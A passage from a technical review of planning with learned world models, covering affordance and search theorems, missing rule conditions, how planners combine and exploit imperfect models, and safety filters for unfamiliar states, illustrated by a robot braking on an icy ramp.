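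They prove that an agent that plans well enough must already have a partial world model of this kind. Suppose that, on any long task, the chance that the agent's success probability falls more than ζ short of the best possible is at most δ, independently of its other tasks. The theorem also assumes that the agent acts deterministically, that the environment works the same way in every task, that some policy leads from any state to any other, and that at least one state affords two actions. Then the agent's choices reveal an estimate P̂ of the probability P of each outcome of an afforded action, with

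Pr(|P̂ − P| ≥ φ + ε) ≤ ρ^(nε) / (1 − ρ),

where φ = ½ · √((1 + ζ) / (n(1 − ζ))) and ρ = 2√(δ(1 − δ)), for δ below ½.

In the proof, the agent chooses between two goals that both require taking an action n times. One is to reach a certain outcome at most k times, and the other is to reach it more than k times. The agent's first move shows which goal it has chosen. The value of k at which its choice switches is close to the median number of times the outcome occurs, so k/n estimates the outcome's probability. For n = 100, ζ = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the chance of an error above about 0.105 is 0.04%.

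This bound covers only afforded actions and assumes the competence engineers want from a world model, so it doesn't help them build a safe planner for unfamiliar states.

Their other theorem is about search. If a task needs one particular sequence of five actions, and each state has 20 possible actions, random search takes 3.2 million attempts on average. If the list of afforded actions has only four per state and always includes the necessary one, search takes 1,024. But if the list omits a necessary action, the search never succeeds. Khetarpal and colleagues therefore let the search sometimes try actions outside the list. Their adaptive version needs at most e(2L + 3) times as many attempts as a search that tries unlisted actions at the best fixed rate, where L is the sequence length, or about 35 times as many for five actions. The theorem treats failed attempts only as lost time, which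 is reasonable in a simulator but not for a robot that could hit a wall.

In a simulated block-moving task with seven blocks, planning with affordances earned an average reward of 0.21, compared with −0.84 for a language model that predicted the outcomes of all actions. Each average comes from only four runs. Errors in the conditions can make planning fail even when every prediction is right. In another test, search with wrong affordances failed badly even though the world model was a perfect simulator.

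### Conditions that leave something out

An engineer who reads the braking rules can see that none of them mentions slope. If each rule also required a level floor, none would apply on the ramp, and the product would give every outcome the same probability instead of a confident wrong forecast. Learned preconditions for robot models can't be checked by reading them. One of OneLife's published laws has a similar gap. It lets the character make a stone pickaxe with one wood and one stone, but the game also requires a crafting table nearby. A player who read the law would notice the omission, but a planner using it would try to craft the pickaxe without a table.

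Reading a program is harder when it has thousands of lines and the reader doesn't know the missing circumstance either. Developers therefore usually accept a program if it reproduces a sample of recorded transitions. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) shows how this test fails in a small chess-like game. If both generals are still alive at the move limit, the player with more pieces wins. This rule decides about 2.5% of random games but about half of skilled ones. The chance that N random games never show the rule is (1 − r)^N, where r is the fraction of random games it decides. For 40 games, that chance is 36%.

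Aguilar Martín left one rule out of a game's description and had a GPT-5.4 model write the game as code 20 times. Nine programs passed the test, and each time the sample contained no game decided by the missing rule. Planners using those programs scored 34.5% against an opponent with the true rules, compared with 49.9% when both sides had the true rules. Programs written from the complete description all passed, and planners using them scored 47.1%. The language model still didn't infer the missing rule when given more example games.

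Conditions on a single number are easier to learn than conditions on two. *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) tested a cart with an unmentioned wall and a pendulum with an unmentioned stop. When the sample included collisions, GPT-5 models wrote the exact rule in 105 of 111 attempts. When the obstacle was a patch of ground in a two-dimensional plane, they wrote the exact rule in none of 156 attempts. They usually replaced the patch with a limit on one coordinate, although a three-line curve fit could often locate the patch from the same data. This matters for the ramp because braking there works only if the friction coefficient exceeds the tangent of the slope, which is a condition on two numbers.

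The same paper explains why a random test can miss such an error. If two models with Lipschitz constant L differ by η at one point, they differ by at least η − 2Lr at distance r. Their difference therefore exceeds a tolerance ε everywhere within distance (η − ε)/(2L), and a random test can detect it anywhere in that region. But a wall or an if-statement can change a program's prediction abruptly, so the program can be exact up to that point and completely wrong beyond it. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) argues that code avoids compounding error because every step is exact, but this holds only where the rules are complete.

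Other recent systems try to find missing conditions through exploration or better-structured code. *OPINE-World* (2026) compares each prediction with what happens and revises its program when they differ. *Memento 3* (2026) can keep several rule-based world models in parallel. *CASSANDRA* (2026) has a language model write every precondition as a separate function that checks one aspect of the state, which should make omissions easier to spot. It also prompts the model to make conditions as general as possible. Generality helped PoE-World's rules work in altered Pong, but it would keep a braking rule active on the ramp.

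Most of this evidence comes from games whose states are already lists of named objects and numbers. Piriyakulkij and colleagues had to repair the object detector by hand for each Atari game, so they tested only two. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) notes that programs are verifiable and reusable but that developers must build them separately for each environment. A robot with a camera would also depend on its perception system to determine whether the floor is ice, and therefore which rules apply.

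*GATS* (2026) combines rules with other models so that the planner gets a prediction even when no rule applies. It uses a matching rule if there is one, otherwise statistics from past transitions, and a language model's prediction if neither is available. It assigns every language model prediction a confidence of 0.5, regardless of how reliable the model is in that situation.

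## How a planner uses weighted models and exploits their errors

Even with ideal weights, the planner needs a rule for using them. Suppose the robot is travelling at 4 m/s with a wall 6 m ahead. Its sensors can't distinguish a dry floor from an icy one, so the two braking models each get a weight of ½. If the robot brakes now, model A predicts a stop after 1.02 m and model B a stop after 8.15 m. The penalty is 100 for a crash and 0 for a safe stop.

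If a planner averages the two distances, it gets 4.59 m and predicts no crash. If it instead averages the costs under each model, it gets ½ · 0 + ½ · 100 = 50, which is correct because the robot has an even chance of hitting the wall.

With weights w_k, predicted outcomes x_k and a cost function C, the first planner computes C(Σ_k w_k · x_k) and the second Σ_k w_k · C(x_k). The two agree if the cost is a linear function of the outcome, such as a delay proportional to distance. A crash cost jumps at the wall, so averaging the predictions first can make the cost too low or too high. If B's weight is 10%, the average distance is 1.73 m and the first planner computes no crash cost, although the expected cost is 10. If B's weight is 75%, the average is 6.37 m and it computes the full crash cost, although there is a 25% chance of stopping in time.

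The right calculation depends on what the weights mean. On the floor halfway between icy and dry, equal weights described a real blend, so averaging the one-step predictions worked. Here the weights are the probabilities that each model is right, so the planner should average the costs computed under each model.

The same problem arises with a single world model that predicts several possible futures. According to *VJEPA* (2026), planning on the mean prediction takes little compute and often works well when the futures cluster around one outcome, but it can ignore unlikely but very bad ones. *MDN-VJEPA* (2026) also notes that the same trained model can lead to different decisions depending on whether the planner uses its mean or its whole distribution.

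### Keeping one model for a whole rollout

A rollout has many steps, so the planner also has to decide when to switch between models. The table compares three methods on two floors. The first is the unknown floor, where the weights are equal throughout. The second is dry for half a metre and then icy, and the weights are correctly higher for model A on the dry part and for model B on the ice.

| Method | Unknown floor | Dry floor, then ice |
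|---|---|---|
| Average the predicted speeds at every step | stops after 1.81 m | stops after 4.66 m |
| Draw a new model at every step | stops after about 1.9 m on average | stops after 4.66 m |
| Keep the model drawn at the start | half the rollouts stop after 1.02 m, half hit the wall | stops after 1.02 m |
| Real outcome | even chance of a crash | stops after 4.66 m |

If the planner draws a new model every tenth of a second, it underestimates the danger on the unknown floor. The simulated floor keeps switching between dry and icy, so the lucky and unlucky draws cancel out and fewer than one rollout in 100,000 reaches the wall. Keeping one model for the whole rollout gives the correct expected cost of 50, because a real floor that is icy at the first step is still icy at the tenth.

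*Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua et al., 2018) introduced this method, called trajectory sampling, as part of PETS. PETS runs many rollouts through an ensemble of networks, either keeping one network per rollout or drawing a new one at each step, and averages the results. On a simulated running robot, it needed 8 times less experience than one standard method without a world model and 125 times less than another. Its networks all learn from the same data, so PETS does not need to switch between them at the boundaries of the regions where each is reliable.

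When models are specialised, a rollout has to switch models as it moves from one model's region into another's. On the second floor, a rollout that still uses model A after reaching the ice predicts a stop 3.6 m too early. One remedy is to draw a single random number u between 0 and 1 for each rollout, then use model A wherever its local weight exceeds u and model B elsewhere. On the unknown floor, model A's weight stays at ½, so each rollout uses the same model throughout. At the edge of the ice, the weight falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0, so nearly every rollout switches to model B.

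Switching also requires one model to be able to continue from a state that another predicted. Latent world models with separate encoders usually can't do this, so each has to finish its own rollout, and the planner can combine only the costs of those rollouts.

### Expected cost, a penalty or the worst case

Averaging costs is one decision rule among several. Let C_k(a) be the cost of plan a under model k. The planner could choose the plan that minimises

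- the expected cost, Σ_k w_k · C_k(a);
- the expected cost plus a penalty, Σ_k w_k · C_k(a) + λ · σ(a), where σ(a) is the weighted standard deviation of the models' costs and λ sets the strength of the penalty;
- the worst cost among credible models, max C_k(a) over all models with a weight of at least c.

Suppose the robot also has an emergency brake with metal spikes that grip any floor. It always stops the robot in time but does damage with a cost of 20. With λ = 1 and c = 1%, ordinary braking has these costs under the rules.

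| Weight on model B | Expected cost | With penalty | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| 5% | 5 | 26.8 | 100 |
| 1% | 1 | 10.9 | 100 |

When B's weight is 50%, every rule chooses the spikes. At 5%, the expected-cost rule chooses ordinary braking and the other two still choose the spikes. At 1%, only the worst-case rule still chooses them. That rule changes abruptly at its threshold. If B's weight drops to 0.9%, the planner ignores B and calculates no risk.

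Penalties for uncertainty became popular through *MOPO* (2020), a method for training a policy from recorded data alone. It replaces the predicted reward r(s, a) at each step with

r(s, a) − λ · u(s, a),

where u estimates the world model's error. It proves that the resulting policy does as well as any alternative, minus an amount that grows with the uncertainty along the alternative's path. This holds only if u never understates the model's error. In practice u is often the disagreement of an ensemble, which can miss errors that the members share. MOReL, a related method, ends a rollout wherever uncertainty is high.

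A penalty on disagreement about states can also discourage harmless plans. If the wall were 20 m away, both braking models would predict a safe stop, but they would still disagree by more than seven metres about where the robot stops, so MOPO's formula would penalise braking. Braking would have the same cost under both models, so the penalty σ(a) would be zero.

The worst-case rule comes from robust control. *Model-Based Online Decision Making via Generative Trajectory Planning* (2026) approximates it by taking the minimum of an ensemble's predicted returns when it updates a plan and the median when it evaluates one. On a simulated four-legged robot, where small prediction errors quickly led to unstable states that ended the episode, this did much better than an optimistic version that used the median and the maximum. The comparison shows that optimism was harmful, but it doesn't establish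 whether the worst case beats a plain average.

All these rules fail when every model is wrong in the same direction. On the icy ramp with a wall 10 m ahead, both models predict that the robot will stop within 8.15 m, so the expected cost, penalty and worst-case cost of ordinary braking are all zero. The planner brakes normally, and the robot hits the wall.

### Why the best-looking plan is usually overrated

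A planner can overestimate the plan it picks even if its estimates are correct on average. Suppose it compares N equally good plans, and each estimated value contains an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The planner picks the plan with the largest error. If Φ(x) is the probability that one error is below x, all N are below x with probability Φ(x)^N, so the largest error averages 1.54 for 10 plans, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000.

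A short argument shows how fast this overestimate can grow. If M is the largest error, then for any t > 0

exp(t · E[M]) ≤ E[exp(t · M)] ≤ N · exp(t²/2).

The first step uses Jensen's inequality, and the second replaces the largest of the N terms with their sum. Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives E[M] ≤ (ln N)/t + t/2. The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2 ln N), which gives E[M] ≤ √(2 ln N). For errors with standard deviation σ, the bound is σ · √(2 ln N).

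Smith and Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) shows that it can occur with a single candidate if a system accepts only changes that look like improvements. If a change really makes things worse by 1 and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 1, the error averages 1.53 when the system accepts the change.

More search can still lead to better plans, even when the planner overestimates the plan it picks. If the plans' true values also vary with a standard deviation of 1, half of the best-looking plan's apparent lead over the average plan is real on average. Its true value is then 1.1 above the average plan's when the planner compares 10 plans, and 2.3 above when it compares 1,000.

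Search becomes dangerous when the estimated values of some plans have much larger errors than others. Suppose that, of 1,000 equally good plans, 990 have errors with a standard deviation of 1, and the other ten cross a region where the standard deviation is 10. One of those ten then looks best about 99% of the time. This happens even if the planner isn't designed to seek out the unreliable region, because large errors produce the most extreme estimates.

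### Search finds the gate's mistakes

Local weights should shrink these errors, but they add a new kind when the weights themselves are wrong. If a gate gives model A too much weight on ice, late braking looks safe and the trip looks short. If it gives model B too much weight on dry floor, the robot seems to need a long stopping distance. A planner optimizing for short trips will choose plans that rely on the error on ice and avoid plans affected by the error on dry floor.

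Suppose the robot is crossing an icy hall and can brake at any of N places, and the gate has an independent 1% chance of mistaking each place for dry floor. Each misclassified place seems to allow later braking than any correctly classified one, so the planner chooses a misclassified place whenever there is one. The chance of this is 1 − 0.99^N, which is 10% for 10 places, 63% for 100 and more than 99.99% for 1,000. The gate would still be 99% accurate in a test on randomly chosen places, so engineers should also test a gate on the states that the planner's chosen plans lead to.

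Less extreme weights give some protection if the planner averages costs. Where the gate wrongly favors A but gives it a weight of only 90%, late braking still has an expected cost of 10. However, a softmax gate may give A nearly 100% far from its training data.

### Measuring exploitation in learned world models

To measure exploitation, researchers execute plans that score well under a model and compare the results with the model's predictions. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026) did this in *CriticJEPA* with a simulated four-legged robot that walks through a maze. The planner improves its actions by following the gradient of the predicted distance to the goal. The real error after execution fell from 25.3 to 23.0 over the first 10 search steps, then was 22.8 after 30 steps and 23.4 after 90. The predicted error kept falling, so the gap between prediction and reality nearly doubled, from 8.6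 to 16.7.

The gradient search also produced plans that the model could not rank. The model picked the best of eight recorded action sequences 27% of the time, about twice as often as chance, but it picked the best of eight plans from the search 12% of the time, which is no better than chance.

More search can likewise lower predicted costs without improving results when a planner samples actions instead of following gradients. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Scoring?*, quadrupled the number of samples on 112 simulated manipulation tasks. The predicted cost fell on 108 of them, but successes with DINO-WM went from 45 to 43. With JEPA-WM, a related model, successes rose from 27 to 34, which could be due to chance.

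Jia and colleagues also compared each failed plan with a sequence of actions known to reach the goal. With DINO-WM, the known solutions had an average predicted cost of 0.58, compared with 0.32 for the failed plans that the search chose. The cost function separated successes from failures well when applied to real outcomes, scoring 0.94 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing, but it scored only 0.54 on predicted outcomes.

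Planners sometimes fail because their search misses a plan that the model would rate highly. On a simulated pushing task, the models usually rated the known solution better than anything the planner had tried. Quadrupling the number of samples on that task raised successes from 62 to 70 out of 96 with DINO-WM and from 68 to 70 with JEPA-WM. *IMWM* (2026) also found that replacing a learned model with the true dynamics barely helped a planner with a limited search budget.

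The main cause of the planner's failures seems to depend on the size of the model's errors. Jia and colleagues kept the pushing task and planner fixed and reduced the numerical precision of DINO-WM's predictor. At full precision, misranking caused 22% of the planner's failures on 32 development tasks. It caused 80% at 6 bits and 100% at 3 bits.

A planner can succeed often even when its model ranks candidate plans poorly. *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (Zhang and Li, 2026) reports that enlarging the search on a pushing task from 5 rounds of 64 samples to 30 rounds of 300 raised JEPA-WM's success with a single plan from 12.5% to 67.4%. On a maze task with the larger search, the model's top-ranked final candidate succeeded 75.7% of the time, and a random final candidate 76.9%. The search had moved all the candidates into a good area, where the model's scores no longer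 separated better candidates from worse ones. Replanning from new observations raised success on the maze from 77.1% to 91.0%, though in the braking example it came too late.

### Averaging several models' costs

If the models make different mistakes, a plan that exploits one model's errors may score badly under the others. In *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?*, Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) averaged the costs from three copies of a world model, trained with different random seeds, and added a penalty for disagreement. On a simulated pushing task, the success rate was 92.0%, compared with 89.6% for a single copy. A single copy with three times as many samples reached 89.3%, so the gain came from combining models, not from extra computation. But over nine planned comparisons, the average gain was only half a percentage point.

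Averaging M copies of a model reduces the standard deviation of their independent errors from σ to σ/√M, but leaves the error they share unchanged. Copies trained by the same method shared at least 72% of their error on the best candidates. Copies trained by different methods shared less and tended to gain more from averaging. By the same reasoning, specialists trained on different surfaces might benefit more than copies, provided the planner gives little weight to specialists outside their regions. Lu and colleagues gave every copy equal weight in every state, so they didn't test this.

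They also show which errors matter to a planner. An error that adds the same amount to every plan's cost doesn't change which plan looks best. In two cases, further training reduced prediction error by 23%, but it closed 57% of the gap between the model's choices and those made with the true outcomes in one case and only 8% in the other. A constant error matters when the alternative has a known cost, as the emergency brake does. If the models understate every ordinary plan's cost by 30, the planner may never use the brake.

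Before averaging, Lu and colleagues rescaled each model's costs to have the same mean and spread across the candidate plans. This keeps one latent model from dominating because of its units, but it can also hide how bad a predicted outcome is. If model A predicts costs between 0 and 1 and model B between 0 and 100, a crash predicted by B counts about as much after rescaling as a short delay predicted by A, so a planner that has to avoid crashes needs costs in real units.

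*EfficientTDMPC* (Evers, Meo and colleagues, 2026) used a single network throughout each rollout and averaged the predicted returns. Adding two, four or eight such networks to an existing agent improved its scores during training by 10%, 22% and 33% on five simulated control tasks. But an ensemble doesn't always help a planner, as the navigation test in *Learning from World Feedback* showed.

### Limits on search

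If more optimisation mainly exploits the world model's errors, the planner can stop earlier. In *CriticJEPA*, a separate network learns from recorded trajectories to propose plans, and the planner uses the world model only to choose among them. Choosing from 100 proposals without gradient search gave a real error of 20.2, lower than any amount of gradient search achieved. A variant then improves each proposal for a few steps, with a penalty for moving far from the original.

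Jia and colleagues went further and stopped using the model to choose actions. They found 30 recorded action sequences with similar starting and final hand positions, averaged them and executed the result. This solved 127 of 168 new manipulation tasks, compared with at most 87 when the model chose among the same recordings. But the method needs many demonstrations and the hand's target position, and without the target it solved only 13. On the pushing task it solved 44 of 96, while a search that started from demonstrations solved about 80. A strict limit on search therefore loses much of the benefit of a good model.

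Planning fewer steps ahead also limits exploitation. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if it prefers one policy to another when reality has the opposite preference. The paper proves that practically every imperfect model is exploitable on a rich enough set of policies, but that large reversals are impossible over a short horizon. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the model and reality can't disagree by more than ε in opposite directions as long as the effective horizon is at most

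H = ½ · [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)].

Here δ is the largest difference between the predicted and real probabilities of any set of next states, over all states and actions. For δ = 0.01 and ε = 1, the safe horizon H is 11 steps. A model that is completely wrong in even one state has δ = 1, which reduces H to two steps.

Correct local weights could keep δ small on both ice and dry floor, which would allow longer plans. But a single icy ramp among the possible states raises δ back to 1, even if the robot would never go there. A two-step limit would also let the braking planner predict only 0.2 seconds ahead, too short to account for the wall in time.

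### The costs of pessimism

In *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Chang, Henaff and colleagues (2026) added a planner to an agent. Its normalised score on five standard locomotion tasks fell from 1.46 to 0.67, although its world model was about as accurate as that of TD-MPC2, an agent that benefits from planning. They traced the drop to the agent's value function, which estimates the reward to come after a three-step rollout. Choosing actions with the planner made those estimates far too high.

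Using the lowest of ten value estimates, with a few smaller changes, raised the score to 1.54. Replacing the minimum with the mean only during planning lowered the score by 0.33. On another group of tasks, where rewards are frequent and episodes never end early, the same replacement lowered the score by only 0.02, and the pessimistic planner scored 0.81, versus 0.84 for the original agent without a planner. These results are evidence for pessimism about long-term value, but not for pessimism about the next state.

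Evers and colleagues found a similar pattern when they penalised uncertain returns while training an agent's policy. The penalty helped on tasks that can end early, as when a robot falls, but not on the others. On one walking task, a penalty strength of 10 worked best, and a strength of 30 was still better than no penalty. A crash can end the braking task early, so a penalty would probably help there too.

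Lu and colleagues also varied the penalty on disagreement. When they tested choices from fixed sets of plans, the average without a penalty beat a single model in 16 of 18 cases. A penalty strength of 1 reduced this to 12 cases, and a strength of 2 reduced it to 11. But in full planning runs on the pushing task, the success rate was 92.0% with a strength of 1 and 90.8% without a penalty. The best strength therefore depends on the task and on whether the planner can replan.

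Pessimism can also discard good options. In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) maximise expected return over many plausible world models, without a penalty. Their agent also receives its recent history, so it can adapt to whichever model is right. It was competitive with leading pessimistic methods and set new records on seven datasets. In a simple example, it did well on low-quality data where pessimism failed, probably because a pessimistic agent stays close to recorded behaviour even when that behaviour is poor. *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (2026) similarly argues that penalties keep an agent from using what its model has learned beyond the data.

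Avoiding uncertain predictions doesn't necessarily make an agent safer. *Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary* (Liu et al.) discarded imagined rollouts with high ensemble disagreement and rewarded the agent for exploring uncertain states in the real environment. In a driving simulator, the agent scored 476, compared with 375 for DreamerV3, which it builds on. Its crash intensity was also higher, at 3,064 compared with 2,449, but it drove about 28% further, so crash intensity per metre was nearly the same.

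### Retraining on the states the planner visits

Another remedy is to execute the plans, record what happens and train the model on the results, as Ross and Bagnell proposed. Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025) tested this with DINO-WM and a gradient-based planner in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*. They compared it with adversarial training, which slightly changes recorded states and actions in the direction that most increases the model's error. The model is then trained to predict the original outcome from the changed inputs. The table shows success rates in simulation.

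| Model and planner | Pushing | Wall navigation | Maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, gradient search | 76% | 80% | 68% |
| Retrained on executed plans, gradient search | 76% | 80% | 88% |
| Adversarial training, gradient search | 92% | 96% | 98% |
| Original model, cross-entropy search | 92% | 82% | 92% |

Retraining on executed plans helped only in the maze. It left the predicted cost almost as uneven as before, so the gradient search could still get stuck in false minima. Adversarial training smoothed the cost and needed no simulator. With the cross-entropy method, predicted and real results on the maze nearly matched even under the original model, so the results provide little evidence about whether planners that sample actions need either remedy.

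Adversarial training adds no new outcomes to the training data. If engineers applied it to the dry-floor model, they would train it to predict a 1.02 m stop even when the readings change slightly. This is useful if the change is noise, but harmful if it is the first sign of ice.

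## Detecting and handling states that no model covers

Weights that sum to 1 compare the models with one another, so they can't show that every model is wrong. Suppose the robot is on the icy ramp, where the estimated density of training data is one in a billion for model A and one in a million for model B. The density rule gives B a weight of 0.999, and the combined model predicts a stop after 8.15 m, although the robot never stops. If both densities were a thousand times higher, the weights would be the same. Smoothing strong enough to outweigh both densities makes the weights equal and changes the prediction to a stop after 4.59 m, which is no better.

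Gates have the same limit, because adding a constant to all of a gate's scores leaves the softmax weights unchanged. The planner therefore also needs an absolute measure of whether any model is reliable in the current state.

### A "none of these" component

One way to get such a measure is to add a component for states that no model covers. It has a prior share π₀ and a broad density U(x), spread over every state the sensors could report. Its weight is

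w₀(x) = π₀ · U(x) / (π₀ · U(x) + Σ_j z_j · D_j(x)),

where π₀ and the models' constants z_j together sum to 1.

Suppose π₀ is 1%, the two braking models share the rest equally, and U assigns probability 0.001 to each of 1,000 kinds of state. On level ice, where the densities are 0.01 and 0.99, the new component gets a weight of 0.002% and has almost no effect. On the ramp it gets 95%, and B's weight drops to 5%. The smoothing term in the density rule has a similar form, but it divides its weight among the existing models, whereas the new component has its own forecast.

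That forecast has to be broad enough. Suppose the wall is 10 m ahead, a crash carries a penalty of 100, and using the emergency brake with the spikes carries a penalty of 20. If the component predicts a stop anywhere between 0 and 100 m with equal probability, ordinary braking has an expected penalty of 86, so the planner uses the spikes. If it predicts a stop between 0 and 12 m, the expected penalty is 16, so the planner brakes normally and the robot hits the wall.

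Engineers could avoid guessing a range by giving the component a fixed high penalty, such as 100. This keeps the planner off the ramp, but it doesn't help a robot already there if every action gets the same penalty. The new component then adds 95 to the penalty for both ordinary braking and the spikes, so the choice between them depends on B's remaining 5% weight. B predicts that ordinary braking will stop the robot safely, so the planner chooses it. The planner needs at least one action, such as the spikes, whose outcome engineers know without relying on the models, and that action has to be exempt from the fixed penalty.

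The "none of these" component can also be weighted by its recent prediction errors, as in Doya and colleagues' method. Suppose the component predicts no change in speed, with a standard deviation of 1 m/s. On the ramp, B's error after a tenth of a second is 0.098 m/s. With B's σ at the earlier setting of 0.2 m/s, this error is well within the expected range, and the evidence favours B by about 4 to 1 at every step. If B's usual error on level ice is 0.02 m/s and engineers set σ to match, one step of braking favours "none of these" by more than 3,000 to 1.

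### Detectors of unfamiliar states

Because densities are hard to estimate in a latent space, most detectors for world models use a substitute. Jing and Boularias trained a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses a state and then reconstructs it, on the same states as the world model. It should reconstruct unfamiliar states poorly, so the planner adds its error for every predicted state to the cost of the plan:

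cost = (distance of the last state from the goal) + w · Σ_i (reconstruction error of state i).

Jing and Boularias used small training sets of random actions so that the world model would have gaps. In simulation, the penalty reduced the final arrangement's distance from the goal by 7% for a pile of granules, 27% for a rope and 42% for a cloth. Each figure comes from five scenes and uses the best of four penalty weights. On the cloth task, the distance was 5.4 with a weight of 0.25, 8.2 with 0.375 and 6.1 with 0.5, so chance probably explains part of the differences. Jing and Boularias suspect that a heavy penalty outweighs the goal.

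This detector examines each predicted state but not the step that led to it, so it can miss a false prediction that lands in a familiar state. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025), a world model had no data on a car entering a certain dangerous region. When a rollout drove the car in, the model predicted that it would jump to a safe, familiar place. In a related test, a safety check based on the density of predicted states recognised only 56% of unsafe states, compared with 87% when the density also covered the action. A check based on disagreement between an ensemble's predictions did best, at 95%.

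Liu and colleagues use ensemble disagreement to decide which imagined rollouts an agent may learn from. Five small networks each predict the encoding of the next observation. The filter flags a state if the networks' disagreement is more than two standard deviations above the running average for that step of the rollout, and discards the rollout if at least a quarter of its states are flagged. Separate averages for each step worked better than one overall average, because disagreement normally rises as a rollout gets longer.

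However, this threshold is relative, like the weights. If disagreement doubled in every state, the averages and standard deviations would soon double too, and the filter would keep the same rollouts. The filter also runs only during training, so it does not stop the finished agent from acting in an unfamiliar state.

Another detector uses surprise, which measures how much a new observation changes the world model's estimate of the current state. *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (Zollicoffer, Chopra et al.) uses it to find faulty sensors. The agent keeps the combination of sensors that causes the least surprise and ignores the rest. In tests in a driving simulator and on robot navigation tasks, with faults such as glare, blocked views and delayed images, it generally kept more of its reward than agents without this check.

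Agents with one camera use reconstruction error instead. If an image's error is still more than five standard deviations above normal after noise removal, the agent ignores the image and relies on its own predictions until a clean image arrives. The same procedure raised the quality score of videos generated by Cosmos, a large video model, from 0.755 to 0.810 when the input was noisy.

An agent should ignore a surprising sensor only if the sensor, rather than the world model, is wrong. On the ramp, model B predicts that the speed will fall to 3.9 m/s, while the speedometer still reads 4 m/s. An agent that ignored the speedometer would keep B's false prediction. Zollicoffer and colleagues tested broken sensors, not changed physics, and at least one sensor always worked in their tests with several sensors. The single-camera check would accept a clear image of the ramp because nothing is wrong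 with the image.

### Safety filters that act early

Ordinary braking cannot stop the robot once it is on the ramp, so a warning has to come earlier. A latent safety filter checks each proposed action by looking ahead in the world model. It uses a margin ℓ(z), which is negative if latent state z is a failure. It also uses a safety value V(z), which is the lowest margin the robot will reach from z if it acts as safely as possible. If the proposed action leads to a state whose safety value is too low, a fallback policy takes over and steers towards states with higher values.

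UNISafe, the filter that Seo and colleagues built, also counts unreliable predictions as failures. It replaces the margin with

min{ℓ(z), κ · (ε − u)},

where u is the ensemble's disagreement, ε the highest acceptable disagreement and κ a positive scaling constant. The filter then keeps the robot away from uncertain states and from any state where it can no longer avoid them. On level ice that leads to the ramp, the robot would have to start braking at least 8.15 m before the top.

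Seo and colleagues set ε by conformal prediction, which chooses a threshold from held-out data. They take a high quantile of the disagreement along each held-out familiar trajectory, then choose ε so that nearly all these quantiles fall below it. This limits false alarms on familiar trajectories. It doesn't guarantee that the filter will catch any given share of unfamiliar ones, because the held-out data contain none.

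The filter was tested from 1,000 starting positions on a simulated arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| UNISafe with a simpler uncertainty measure | 54% | 18% | 28% |

The simpler measure doesn't distinguish the model's ignorance from ordinary randomness in the task. It prevented slightly more failures, but the arm ran out of time in more than a quarter of its trials. When a real arm played Jenga, the tower also collapsed less often with UNISafe than with the filter for known failures. Seo and colleagues assume that the robot starts in a safe, familiar state and that no unexpected disturbance occurs.

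UNISafe can miss states that look familiar but behave differently. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) trained a world model on 1,500 trajectories of a simulated car, then added a slippery region where the car moved 1.5 times as fast. The ensemble's disagreement was no higher inside the region than outside, and the car hit an obstacle. The same would happen to the braking robot on ice that looks like dry floor.

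The paper's own filter measures the world model's error directly by comparing the predicted latent state with the one inferred from the new observation at each step. It uses recent errors to set a radius q around the next prediction, then scores the proposed action by the lowest safety value within that radius. If an error exceeds the radius, the filter enlarges later radii. Errors rose sharply in the slippery region, and the filter steered the car away in time.

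Cao and Bansal ran 480 trials in which a real robot arm had to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. When camera images were delayed, their filter rescued twice as many failing runs as the best alternative. In a simulated task with similar mismatches, UNISafe had the fewest failures but often stalled because it kept classifying the arm's state as unfamiliar.

They prove a limit on how often the error exceeds the radius, but it is loose for short runs. With their simulation settings, a 100-step run satisfies the limit even if the error exceeds the radius at 47% of the steps. The limit also assumes that the new run resembles the calibration runs, and it doesn't guarantee safety.

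Another drawback of observed error is that the robot must act before it can measure any. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) applies the same idea to a world model made of rules and raises an alarm when one rule fails twice in a row. If a rule fails by chance on 1% of steps, waiting for a second failure reduces false alarms from one in 100 steps to about one in 10,000. It also delays the alarm. At a tenth of a second per step, the braking robot has travelled 0.8 m down the ramp before the alarm is raised.

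A filter also can't respond to a hazard that its sensors don't register. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025), a robot had to lift a pan off a hotplate before it overheated. The filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials with an infrared camera, but failed 85% of the time with only an ordinary camera.

### The cost of excessive caution

A filter that refuses every action stops the robot from causing accidents, but also from doing anything useful. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, 2026) measured this loss of usefulness in a simulated maze, where a planner pushes a ball to a goal past a randomly placed block. If the filter refuses a push, the ball brakes. They set each filter's threshold to accept about 2% of dangerous actions.

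| Filter | Safe actions refused | Goals reached | Wall contacts | Block contacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 72% | 37% | 11% |
| On the planner's latent state | 30% | 39% | 1% | 3% |
| On a separate safety encoder | 19% | 72% | 6% | 1% |

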